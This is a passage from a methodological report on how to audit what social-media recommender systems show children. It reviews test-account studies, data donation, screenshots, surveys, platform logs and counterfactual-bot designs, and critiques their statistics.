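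The result can also depend on how harm is defined. At New Year, content that TikTok restricts to adults was less common for accounts registered as 13-year-olds than for those registered as 40-year-olds in all three countries, though only slightly in France. Content that TikTok bans for everyone was almost three times as common for the child accounts as for the adult accounts in Sweden, somewhat more common for the child accounts in France and about equal in Italy. Children will therefore tend to appear better protected than adults in a study that mostly counts sexual or alcohol-related videos, but may appear to have no extra protection in one that mostly counts banned videos. A rate that combines both types of content depends on the proportion of each.

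The age of the adult account used for comparison also matters. An 18-year-old is legally an adult but probably shares many tastes with younger teenagers. A new account registered to a 40-year-old may first be shown whatever is popular among 40-year-olds, which could include more or less harmful content for reasons unrelated to child protection.

These audits support the conclusion that registering as a 13-year-old does not reliably keep banned videos out of the feed, but they cannot establish whether younger accounts are generally shown more harmful content.

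### Body image and distress

The audits with the most alarming results used accounts that showed an interest in a sensitive subject. For its 2023 audit, Amnesty International ran 40 TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds. According to *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, almost half of what TikTok showed the accounts interested in mental health was potentially harmful after five or six hours on the app, which is most of a week's use at an hour a day. That figure describes a child who keeps returning to the subject, not an ordinary new user. Saffari and Pierri cite this audit and Amnesty's 2025 investigation, *Dragged into the rabbit hole*, as evidence that videos about self-harm and suicidal thoughts can reach new teenage accounts within hours.

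The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) used eight TikTok accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two in each of four English-speaking countries. The accounts paused briefly on videos about body image and mental health. One account in each country also had a username that hinted at a personal concern (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022, guide for parents). These "vulnerable" accounts received three times as many harmful videos as the "standard" ones, and 12 times as many about self-harm, according to Good Morning America's *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*.

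The standard accounts help show the effect of the username, but they paused on the same subjects, so they cannot show what a child without that interest would see. Each group had four accounts, so one extreme feed could also account for much of the difference. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* describes the headline figure of 39 seconds as the interval between videos about mental health and body image, and many videos on those subjects are harmless. TikTok disputed the report.

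The same campaign group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap* in late 2026. It is about looksmaxxing, an online trend in which young men try to change their appearance drastically, sometimes with severe diets or unregulated drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts* (Faisal, 2026) describes six accounts registered as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland. The researchers used them to scroll for two hours, pausing on and liking videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and analysed 6,781 recommended posts.

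*Eight Minutes. That's All It Took*, the Center for Countering Digital Harm's campaign page for the report, is named after the time before one account received harmful looksmaxxing content. Another account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes. These times are probably much shorter than the typical wait. If each account had the same constant chance per minute of being shown such a video, and the average wait were 30 minutes, the fastest of six accounts would take five minutes on average. An auditor should report the median time for all the accounts and how many were never shown such a video.

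Faisal's figures for the whole group are more informative. Five of the six accounts were shown at least one suicide or self-harm post within the two hours, and three fell into what the researchers called a rabbit hole of such content towards the end. This is serious evidence that the feed can become dangerous for a boy who reacts to videos about his looks, though six accounts are too few to show how often this happens.

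In the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) left out "in the second hour", which makes the figure sound like an average for the whole test. The report also expresses it as one such post every 29 seconds, but that depends on how fast the accounts scrolled, which was roughly 565 posts an hour each. The minors' accounts in the advertising audit by Solarova and colleagues, which watched videos on their chosen topic to the end, saw between 65 and 88 an hour. At 80 videos an hour, one in four would mean a rule-breaking post every three minutes.

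Suicide and self-harm recommendations were 19 times as common in the second hour as in the first. The Center for Countering Digital Harm says this happened after its researchers had simulated worsening body anxiety, so the accounts' behaviour had also changed. Faisal describes no matched account that kept its original behaviour, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the new behaviour. The rise is also hard to interpret without the starting number, since it could be from one video to 19 or from ten to 190.

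TikTok replied that the experiment did not reflect how teenagers typically use the app, and that six simulated accounts could not represent every teenager's experience. It also pointed to the safety features in teen accounts and to keyword filters that parents can set. The objection about the number of accounts is fair when someone uses the study to estimate what most boys see, but it is a weaker answer to the finding that an account registered to a 13-year-old received content that TikTok bans for everyone, because one confirmed case is enough to show that the safeguards failed.

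### Misogyny and antisemitism

Several older audits found that accounts following boys' interests were shown misogynistic content. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* cites a 2024 TikTok experiment by Regehr and colleagues, in which the likelihood of encountering misogynistic content rose fourfold in five days. Another 2024 audit, by Baker, Ging and Andreasen, ran ten accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Content such as anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ videos made up 61.5% of what the accounts were shown on YouTube Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok.

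Auditors do not always find the harm they are looking for. In 2021, Williams, Farthing and McIntosh set up five TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls and viewed 600 videos. They judged that one in four promoted harmful ethnic stereotypes, but they saw no weight-loss content or COVID-19 misinformation.

For its report *Amplifying Antisemitism*, ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, created ten TikTok accounts in September 2025, all registered as 15-year-olds in the UK. Eight had an assigned interest, such as left-wing politics, right-wing politics or male lifestyle influencers, and two were controls with none. Analysts trained each account by hand for an hour and a half. They began with videos about school and other teenage subjects, then searched for the assigned interest in two of the later sessions and watched relevant videos to the end. A bot then ran each account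 for 15 minutes a day over 14 days, collecting more than 5,500 videos.

According to the report, a boy interested in male lifestyle influencers was shown antisemitic conspiracy theories after only an hour on TikTok. This finding comes from one account, which by then had been used to search for this subject twice and watch the top results. It is still worrying, because the searches had nothing to do with Jews or politics. In the next session, TikTok showed the account neo-Nazi codes and four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust.

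A left-wing account received a speech by a former Hamas spokesman within an hour and a half, after searches about subjects such as climate protests and refugees. The report describes this account's training in detail, but not that of the other left-wing account. A third account searched for antisemitic code words from the start. Its feed shows that antisemitic videos were available on TikTok, and that users could still find them when some search terms were blocked by using others. It offers little evidence of how a child with an innocent interest would come across them.

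The two control accounts were shown mostly general lifestyle and culture content. Accounts without an interest in politics were much less likely to be shown antisemitic videos, so the interests an account expressed seem to have strongly affected what it was shown. But the report counts videos by theme, such as 233 about conspiracy theories, rather than by whether they were antisemitic, so readers cannot calculate the rate of exposure to antisemitic videos or how much the controls differed from the other accounts.

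The bot may also have strengthened the drift it was recording. ISD's analysts gave it about ten words or hashtags per account, chosen from those already most common in that account's videos. The bot then spent at least a minute watching any video with a similar description. If TikTok had begun to recommend a fringe subject during training, the bot could spend longer on videos about it even if the original persona had no interest in it.

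ISD used a different method for Rumble, a video platform popular with right-wing audiences. Anyone can watch Rumble without an account, and children see the same homepage as adults. The analysts collected 4,412 videos from its "Editor's Picks" section over six months, searched the descriptions for relevant keywords and reviewed the 259 that matched (about 6%). They found slurs, Holocaust distortion and conspiracy theories about Jewish control. Not every match was necessarily antisemitic, so the share of antisemitic videos was probably below 6%, unless the keywords missed many. This part of the study used no accounts or personal feeds, so it shows what a child could find on a page that Rumble promotes to everyone, but not whether an algorithm led children to the videos.

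### Search results

In 21 searches covering seven kinds of harm, Saffari and Pierri found that 35% to 56% of results were harmful. For 13-year-olds, the rates were 37% in Sweden, 42% in France and 43% in Italy. High rates are expected when an account searches for harmful subjects. The more revealing findings are that the stated age made so little difference and that the researchers saw no warning or block on any search.

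Content that TikTok restricts to adults made up 24% to 35% of the search results for accounts registered as 13-year-olds. In Italy and Sweden, this share was within two percentage points of the figure for accounts registered as 40-year-olds, while in France it was about ten points lower. Age may have little effect on TikTok's search results. The same search terms may also bring up much the same videos for everyone, but the researchers did not measure the overlap.

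In Saffari and Pierri's audit, the feed returned to about its earlier rate after the searches. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* found no consistent lasting effect either. After its riskier searches, the share of harmful videos in the 13-year-olds' feeds fell from 10% to 4.5% on TikTok and rose from 6.5% to 10.5% on YouTube. There were two of these accounts on each platform, and the YouTube rise amounts to eight more harmful videos across both. Harmful videos also became slightly more common in the 18-year-olds' YouTube feeds, so any effect was not confined to children.

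A safeguard for search would therefore address a weakness, but it would not protect the larger audience that sees videos in the feed. In Saffari and Pierri's data, the typical video in the feed had at least ten times as many plays as the typical search result, so a harmful video that reaches the feed is likely to be seen by far more people than one that appears only in search.

### Advertising

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer things such as their interests. But it defines advertising as content that a platform is paid to promote. If a make-up company pays an influencer directly, the ban doesn't cover the resulting video, even if TikTok recommends it to a 16-year-old because she likes make-up.

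Solarova and colleagues tested whether this gap matters. In December 2025, they ran three pairs of TikTok accounts in Germany. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, but one was registered to a minor and the other to a young adult. A model sorted the videos into paid ads, other commercial videos and non-commercial ones. Creators had labelled some of the other commercial videos as promotion, but nearly all of those shown to the minors' accounts were unlabelled.

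| Interest and account | Paid ads | Other commercial videos | Other commercial videos that matched the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 21 | 148 | 92% |
| Beauty, adult | 6 | 240 | 64% |
| Fitness, minor | 0 | 45 | 89% |
| Fitness, adult | 301 | 233 | 92% |
| Gaming, minor | 7 | 44 | 93% |
| Gaming, adult | 208 | 93 | 88% |

For fitness and gaming, TikTok showed the minors almost no paid ads. In the beauty pair, the minor received more paid ads than the adult, but only one of her 21 was about beauty. The researchers conclude that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled advertising, and nothing in the results from these accounts clearly contradicts this.

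The other commercial videos closely followed the minors' interests. To measure this, the researchers took the share of an account's commercial videos that matched its interest and subtracted the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. For the minor interested in beauty, the difference was about 86 percentage points (91.9% minus 5.6%). Across the three minors, the difference ranged from 84 to 93 points.

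The paper's main claim is that this profiling was five to eight times stronger than the profiling in adults' paid ads. That compares two different kinds of content as well as two age groups. Among other commercial videos only, the adults' results were 60 to 87 points, so the minors' were higher but not several times higher.

The high match rates could also result from how the accounts behaved. They watched, liked and saved every video on their topic, which would fill their feeds with that topic. A feed full of beauty videos will contain beauty promotions even if TikTok treats them like any other video. To show that the system targets commercial content more closely than other content, an auditor would have to compare the match rates of commercial and non-commercial videos in the same feed. The legal concern applies either way, because the ordinary recommender can deliver personalised marketing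 to a child without a separate advertising system.

The amount of marketing also varied with the child's interest. Commercial videos of all kinds made up 26% of the feed for the minor interested in beauty, but 5% to 6% for those interested in fitness and gaming. There was one account for each interest, so these figures are best treated as examples.

### Children's accounts recommended to adults

None of these audits could have detected a platform recommending children to adults. The strongest public evidence of this is still the 2019 Meta document, in which minors made up 27% of Instagram's suggestions to suspected groomers and 7% of its suggestions to adults in general. Unlike most of the test-account studies, it covers real users and includes a comparison group.

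The main weakness of these figures is that they predate changes to Instagram's protections for teenagers, so they cannot show how often this happens now. They also do not show how many of the recommendations led to contact or abuse.

Outside auditors are badly placed to update the figures because they would have to create accounts that behaved like predatory adults, and the platform might then show them the profiles of real children. They can more safely record which adults a platform suggests to teenage test accounts, as the 5Rights Foundation did. To measure recommendations to adults, a regulator could require the platform to calculate the same two percentages regularly from its own logs. Nobody outside the company would then need to see a child's profile.

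## Measuring what real children see

Test accounts show what a recommender system can serve, but not how many children behave like the accounts. Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll*, a study of 23 British TikTok users aged 14 to 16 in early 2026, is less alarming than most test-account audits. Revealing Reality says it now sees far less self-harm, violence and nudity in most children's feeds than it used to. It worked with the 5Rights Foundation, which has little reason to play down such harm. But this is an impression rather than a count, and 23 children are too few to rule out a serious problem affecting one child in fifty, because a random group of that size would include no such child 63% of the time.

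### Donated histories

In a data donation study, users request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. Article 15 of the GDPR gives users a right of access to these records, and platforms normally have to honour requests within a month. UK law gives users the same right. The auditor doesn't need the platform's help or researchers' separate legal right to platform data.

In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025) tested the method with UK students aged 13 to 18. The researchers presented the study in schools, obtained consent and, for two weeks, sent participants three short surveys a day about their mood and social life. The students then requested their TikTok or Instagram files and opened them in a web tool called Port. Port works on the participant's own device and extracts only the data the researchers specified, so private messages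 never leave the device. Students could look at charts of their own use and delete anything they didn't want to share.

The data an auditor receives depends on the platform. Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, compared data exports with logs of what their automated accounts had watched, and collected files from real users in eight countries.

| Platform | Period covered | Recorded for each item | Main gaps |
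|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 180 days for some users, 455 for others | Link and start time | Creator, title, and whether it was an advert |
| Instagram | 6 to 13 days | Creator and time | Links, and everything watched in the Reels feed |
| YouTube | The account's whole life | Link, title, creator, time, and whether it was an advert | 12% of entries in one export had gone from a later one |

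Donation is therefore much more useful for auditing TikTok than Instagram, where the missing Reels are the videos an auditor would most want to see. The contents of exports can also change. Karnam and colleagues found a record of every like their desktop accounts had made on TikTok in late 2024, but a few months later Mosnar and colleagues found most likes missing from their website accounts' records. As with test accounts, the auditor should check the export in a small pilot before recruiting anyone.

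TikTok's file doesn't record how long the child watched each video. Researchers estimate this from the gap between one start time and the next, but if a child puts the phone down for 20 minutes, the estimate counts the break as viewing. Revealing Reality discarded gaps of more than an hour. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) also compared the gap with the video's length, which is a better check, since a 20-minute gap after a 15-second clip is almost certainly a break.

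### Videos that have disappeared

Researchers can use a donated link only if the video is still available. Seven of the children in Revealing Reality's study donated their TikTok histories for January 2026. By the time the company analysed them in April and May, an average of 22% of the videos were unavailable, with figures for individual children ranging from 13% to 33%.

The missing videos are unlikely to be a random sample. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked harmful videos they had found on Douyin, 17% were gone after one month and 22% after three. Openly harmful videos often disappeared within a month, while disguised ones were more likely to stay up. An auditor who waits will therefore tend to miss some of the worst material.

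If 3% of the videos that can still be retrieved are harmful and 22% of the history is missing, the true exposure rate is between 2.3% (if none of the missing videos were harmful) and 24.3% (if all of them were). Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports only the 3% hides the uncertainty. Dupuis, Musicus and colleagues (2026), in *Response to content prevalence is not adolescent exposure*, discuss a similar use of bounds for missing nutritional data in a study of food marketing on TikTok.

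The best remedy is for the auditor to act quickly, asking for a new export every week or two and saving each video's description and label within days. The auditor may also be able to use identifiers to find some deleted videos in test-account archives or in records saved from other donors. Only the platform may still have copies of the rest.

### Screen recordings and screenshots

A screen recording shows captions, adverts and the child's reactions, and it preserves videos that later disappear. Revealing Reality asked all 23 children to record their screens for three to five minutes, at a time they chose, using their phone's built-in recorder. They could review the clips before sending them.

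These clips show how fast children scroll, but they are too short to measure rare harm. The children in the study who used TikTok averaged 1 hour 41 minutes a day on it, so a four-minute clip covers about 4% of one day's use. Children may also avoid embarrassing videos while recording. Revealing Reality considers this effect "real but modest". An auditor could test this by comparing a child's recorded session with the rest of that child's donated history.

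Automatic screenshots cover much longer periods. The software used in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) captured the screen every five seconds while the phone was in use, then encrypted the images and sent them to a secure server. The 145 participants produced 111 million screenshots in a year. The average of 772,709 per person must be a total, not a daily figure as the paper states, because one screenshot every five seconds gives at most 17,280 a day.

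*Beyond apps* (Chi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to collect 21 million screenshots from 53 adolescents over six months. Most of the variation in what they saw was within apps rather than between them. Researchers who know only that a girl spent two hours on TikTok therefore know little about what she saw there.

Even a screenshot every five seconds misses many videos in a fast feed. Around half or more of the videos in the seven donated TikTok histories were on screen for five seconds or less, and a two-second view has only a 40% chance of being captured. Longer videos appear in several screenshots. Suppose a child skips nine harmless videos after two seconds each and watches a harmful one for 32 seconds. The harmful video is one of ten but will appear in about six in ten screenshots. The auditor has to group screenshots by video to estimate an exposure rate, or state that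 the result is a share of viewing time.

Screenshots also capture bank details, private messages and other people's photos. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), images stayed on the phone until the participant chose to upload them, and participants could delete whole sessions. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label 34,312 screenshots, which meant sending the images to OpenAI. An auditor working with children should look for a model that runs on the auditor's own secure machines. Participants must be able to delete images, but they may delete the material the auditor is looking for, so the software should record how much each participant deleted without recording what it was.

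### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that can record what a web page displays and what the user does. *Counting How the Seconds Count* used a Chrome extension during online TikTok sessions and offered participants another $15 to donate their activity files. Of these participants, 54 provided valid share histories. The donation part included more people than the session part because the researchers had to reject some of the session data.

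A browser extension can time each video directly, so the auditor doesn't have to guess viewing time from the gaps between records. It can also record items the user skipped and any labels on the page. But like test accounts run on a website, it misses the phone app and can stop working when the site changes. A child who agrees to use TikTok on a laptop for a study may also behave differently than on a phone. Extensions are better suited to studying YouTube use on a computer, or to checking the accuracy of another method, than to estimating everything a child sees.

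### Surveys of bad experiences

Researchers can use surveys to ask children whether a sexual image was unwanted or a video was upsetting, which only the child can say. Surveys can also cover several platforms at once. They are much less useful for counting what children saw, because nobody remembers hundreds of short videos.

Zhou and colleagues gave Chinese students aged 12 to 17 a paper survey in class and kept 683 valid responses. They wrote the 13 questions with teachers, tested them on 50 students, and replaced technical terms with phrases such as "dangerous stunts". Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 50.9% had seen life-threatening risk-taking and 49.1% had seen content promoting unhealthy lifestyles. In every age group, more than two thirds had seen at least one of the nine kinds of harm.

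These figures show whether students have ever seen something harmful, not how often they see it. If 3% of videos were harmful and appeared at random, a student who watched 100 videos would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful video. Asking whether students have ever seen one therefore can't distinguish a slightly harmful feed from a very harmful one. Asking how many times it happened in the past week is more informative.

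Among the 14- and 15-year-olds, 64.7% said they rarely or never felt uncomfortable when they saw such content. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmful videos have become normal to these students, but also mention that some may filter out what distresses them. Others may not have wanted to admit discomfort on a form they filled in among classmates. The survey covered two schools, so it can't represent Chinese teenagers in general.

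Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, asked a nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 about harms they had experienced online in the past four weeks, and about the same experiences offline. They found that 9.6% had seen online content encouraging self-harm, and 5.1% had seen such content offline. With 482 respondents, the online figure could plausibly be between 7% and 12%, even before allowing for the survey's weighting.

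Platforms can survey far more people. In 2021, Instagram asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of bad experience, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Slides by Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, describe the method. Each user said whether each of five randomly chosen problems had happened in the last seven days, earlier or never. Users who reported any problems then answered follow-up questions about one of them, including where on Instagram it happened and how often. Meta could link the answers to its own records of how each person used the app.

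Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to a court filing reviewed by Reuters (Claims Journal, 2026). 8.4% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so on Instagram in the previous week, according to Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition.

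Some caution is justified about the figure in Meta's slides that 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds had at least one bad experience in a week. The list of experiences included app crashes and too many adverts, but the figure would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions. Meta also knew the ages only of the 67.5% who finished the survey. People who reported a problem had to answer follow-up questions before giving their age, while those with nothing to report went straight to the age question. If the extra questions made some people give up, the results by age, including those for children, would be too low.

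An auditor of recommendations also needs users' answers about where on the platform each experience happened, because counting them all as recommendations would greatly exaggerate the ranking system's role. Among users of all ages who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said this happened in direct messages. For self-harm, 31.9% had seen it in the main feed or in Stories, and 12.6% in comments.

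### Platform logs

A platform's logs can record every item it displayed, so a study that uses them does not have to rely on memory or on a child's willingness to download a file. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal Meta study that combined such records with a survey. Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, and then sampled the posts they had seen over three months.

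For the 223 who often felt this way, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others, the Oman Observer reported. This category included posts that prominently displayed or judged people's bodies, and Instagram allowed most of them. 段智恆 of the Taiwanese news site cnyes reported that posts with adult themes, risky behaviour, violence or suffering made up 27% of what the dissatisfied group saw, nearly double the share for the others.

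This is stronger evidence about exposure than a survey alone, because the teenagers didn't have to remember the posts. But it doesn't show that the posts caused their dissatisfaction, as Meta's researchers pointed out. They also noted that some teenagers may have looked for such content.

Logs have their own errors. The platform decides what to record and how to label it, and it may not know which users are children. Three of the seven children who donated their TikTok histories had accounts with adult ages, including Noah, 14, who was registered as 36. All three saw adverts for gambling or alcohol, which TikTok doesn't allow advertisers to show to children. If the platform measured exposure only on accounts registered to minors, it would leave these children out and might report that no child had seen such an advert. Linking logs to a survey that asks for the child's real age, as Meta did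 in 2021, avoids some of this problem.

### Consent and who takes part

Parental consent is a parent's legal permission for the child to take part. Assent is the child's own agreement, which matters even where the law requires only the parent's signature. Revealing Reality obtained consent from parents and children. In Yap and colleagues' study, a parent or guardian consented for participants under 16, while older students consented for themselves. The age at which participants can consent for themselves varies by country and type of study.

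Children need to understand a request for their data before they sign. Some teenagers in Yap and colleagues' focus groups thought donating data meant handing over passwords. The researchers recommend a short information sheet, a comprehension test, a demonstration and a chance to ask questions. They offered vouchers whether or not students donated, so nobody had to give up private data to get one.

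The auditor should also tell children in advance whether their parents will see the data. A watch history can suggest that a child is gay or depressed, and some children won't take part if a parent might find out. But the auditor needs a plan for a child who appears to be in immediate danger, so it shouldn't promise complete secrecy. The consent form should explain when the auditor would tell someone and who that would be.

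Yap and colleagues excluded links to the videos students had liked because their ethics board worried that someone could use the links to identify a student, especially if the videos were unpopular. An audit of harmful content needs links to what the child watched, but auditors can label the videos in a secure system, keep the labels and then delete the links.

Many people drop out of data donation studies before donating. In Yap and colleagues' study, 558 students signed up and 358 consented, but the team received only 150 Instagram files and 125 TikTok files. The reported donation rates of 78.9% and 65.8% are shares of the 190 students who completed the final questionnaire. As shares of those who consented, the rates are 42% and 35%. Only 16% of the consenting students were under 16, partly because getting a parent's permission took extra work. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining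 Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), 430 of the 1,590 users invited to donate TikTok data signed up, and 203 of those then dropped out.

People who care about a subject are also more likely to answer questions about it. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 82.9% of respondents had seen self-harm content without searching for it, but about 95% had a history of self-harm, so the figure can't be applied to teenagers in general. An auditor should ask everyone a few basic questions at the start and compare those who donate their data with those who don't. Weighting can correct for differences in age or time spent online, but not for something the auditor didn't measure, such as how distressed the child was.

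### When a few children see most of the harm

Suppose 2% of 10,000 teenagers see 50 harmful items a week and the rest see one.

| Group | Teenagers | Items each | Total items | Share of all exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily exposed | 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 50.5% |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 1 | 9,800 | 49.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1.98 on average | 19,800 | 100% |

Half of all the harmful items go to 200 teenagers, the most exposed 2%. The average of about two items per teenager and the median of one would each suggest a mild problem, so the auditor should report the whole distribution, or at least the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the share of exposures that goes to the top 2%.

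Small studies can easily miss this group. A random sample of seven teenagers would contain none of them 87% of the time. A sample of 125, the number of TikTok files that Yap and colleagues received, would contain two or three on average, and none 8% of the time. If heavily exposed teenagers were half as likely as others to donate, the estimated average would fall from about 2 to 1.5, even in a very large study.

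Meta's body-image study suggests that real exposure is also uneven, though less extremely. The dissatisfied group made up 19% of the teenagers but saw about 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent content, assuming everyone viewed the same number of posts. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, young people with experience of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or suicide had 2.65 times the odds of having seen self-harm or suicide-related content. The children who see the most of this kind of content may therefore be the ones it is most likely to harm.

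A one-week study also can't show whether the same 2% of children are heavily exposed every week or the group changes. If it stays the same, help would need to be aimed at those few children, but if it changes, many more are affected over a year. Repeated data exports from the same children would show which is true.

### Giving test accounts realistic behaviour

Donated histories can correct some of the guesses built into test accounts. Xue, Corso and colleagues showed each account 88 videos a day, based on an earlier estimate of average TikTok use. The seven British teenagers averaged 708 a day, and the lowest average among them was 359. If the same share of their videos were harmful, they would see about eight times as many harmful videos as the test accounts. Seven teenagers are too few to establish a national average, but their histories show that 88 is too low for some teenagers.

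Poppy, a 16-year-old donor, saw 31,656 videos in January and left 62% of them within five seconds. Test accounts that watch every video for the same 20 seconds, or the same one second, behave very differently. An auditor could use a viewing history like hers to set the number and length of sessions, the time of day and the mix of interests. For each subject, the auditor would then calculate how often the child stayed and for how long, and have the test account draw its watch times from that pattern. Drawing them at random, regardless of subject, would remove the signals the system uses to infer what the child likes.

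Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that real teenagers have more interests and longer histories than the accounts in their audit. Donated data can supply the mix of interests, but not the account's history. Surveys can help with actions that data exports record poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that 13% to 26% of students, depending on age, never liked, followed or shared anything, which is another reason to include passive accounts.

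To protect donors, the auditor should combine the habits of several children rather than copy one child's profile. The auditor should also register some accounts as belonging to adults, since some children's real accounts are registered that way. The result is still a simulation, and the children's past feeds partly shaped the habits it uses. Replaying real histories under different conditions is one way to separate the influence of the feeds from that of the children's own preferences.

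## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

Suppose a girl's donated history shows that one in five of the videos TikTok played her was about dieting. She may follow fitness accounts, diet videos may be common that month, or the system may have registered a few pauses and sent her more. The history alone doesn't show how much the ranking contributed. To find out, an auditor has to estimate what the same girl would have seen under a different system, which researchers call the counterfactual. They can't observe her under both systems at the same time, so they approximate the counterfactual with a bot, a second feed or a group of similar users.

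Even then, there may be no single answer to how much is her doing and how much is the algorithm's. In this invented example, the share of diet videos depends on both:

| | Girl who skips diet videos | Girl who pauses on them |
|---|---|---|
| Random feed | 4% | 4% |
| Ranked feed | 3% | 20% |

For the girl who pauses, the ranked feed adds 16 percentage points to her exposure compared with the random one. In the ranked feed, pausing adds 17 points compared with skipping. These effects add up to more than her total exposure because each depends on the other. Pausing changes nothing in a random feed, and ranking slightly reduces exposure for the girl who skips. An auditor who says that ranking "caused" exposure therefore has to specify which users the claim covers and what the ranked feed is being compared with.

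### Counterfactual bots

An early attempt to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices used bots that replayed real people's viewing. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested whether YouTube was pushing people towards extreme politics. They chose 125 histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans who had let the research company Nielsen track their computers. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched a lot of far-right content, because such people were so rare that a random sample would have included hardly any.

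For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's first 30 videos, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 runs.

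The researchers gave each video a partisan score based on its channel and calculated:

preference = experienced − algorithmic

The experienced score comes from the videos in the person's real history, and the algorithmic score comes from the videos that a bot watched by following recommendations. If a person's last 60 videos average 0.15 and the bot's videos average 0.05, the preference is the difference, 0.10, which means the person chose videos that were more partisan than those YouTube would have played.

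This was the usual result for people with far-right viewing habits, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right content they watched. Centrist viewers showed little difference. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to centrist viewing. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that recommendations had, if anything, a moderating effect.

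The preferences the study measured may partly reflect YouTube's earlier influence, because the people in the panel were already using YouTube and any taste they had acquired from its recommendations would count as their own. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection about YouTube in general, arguing that the system learns from users while users learn from the system, and that a comparison at one point in time can't untangle that history. The study also compared people's actual viewing with that of bots that blindly accepted YouTube's suggestions, so it didn't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender.

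The result doesn't settle the question for children on short-video apps. A recommender can move someone's political viewing back towards the centre, but there is no moderate amount of self-harm content for a 13-year-old, so a feed could show her less of it than she would seek out and still be dangerous. The bots also watched at double speed, compressing months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers limit their conclusion to YouTube after its 2019 changes to recommendations.

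Short-video feeds are a bigger problem because they give users fewer choices. On a computer, YouTube users can search, follow a link from another site or choose from dozens of thumbnails, while TikTok's For You feed just plays the next video. A child's TikTok history is therefore mostly a record of what the system selected, and replaying it wouldn't show what the child would have chosen. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations moved towards highly engaging videos sooner and more strongly on Shorts than among regular videos.

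An auditor could adapt the method by replaying a child's reactions instead of her choices. Two copies of the account would behave identically at first. Then one would keep pausing at diet videos as often as the child did, while the other would watch every video for the same length of time. The difference between their feeds would show how much her pauses affect what is recommended. Kaplan and colleagues came close to this with copied TikTok accounts, but they did not use real children's histories.

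### The chronological feed as a baseline

A simpler method is to compare a user's ranked and chronological feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

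Tweets from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, so differences between users can't explain the gap.

But a chronological feed isn't neutral, because it leaves out strangers' posts, as Morosini and colleagues noted, and depends on whom the user follows, which the ranked feed can influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) showed this by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, while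 switching the other way made no detectable difference.

The accounts people followed are a likely explanation. Users who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Afterwards, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This estimate comes from the small group who let an extension record their feeds. People who switched the ranking off kept the accounts they already followed. The two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with, so differences in personality may also explain part of the result.

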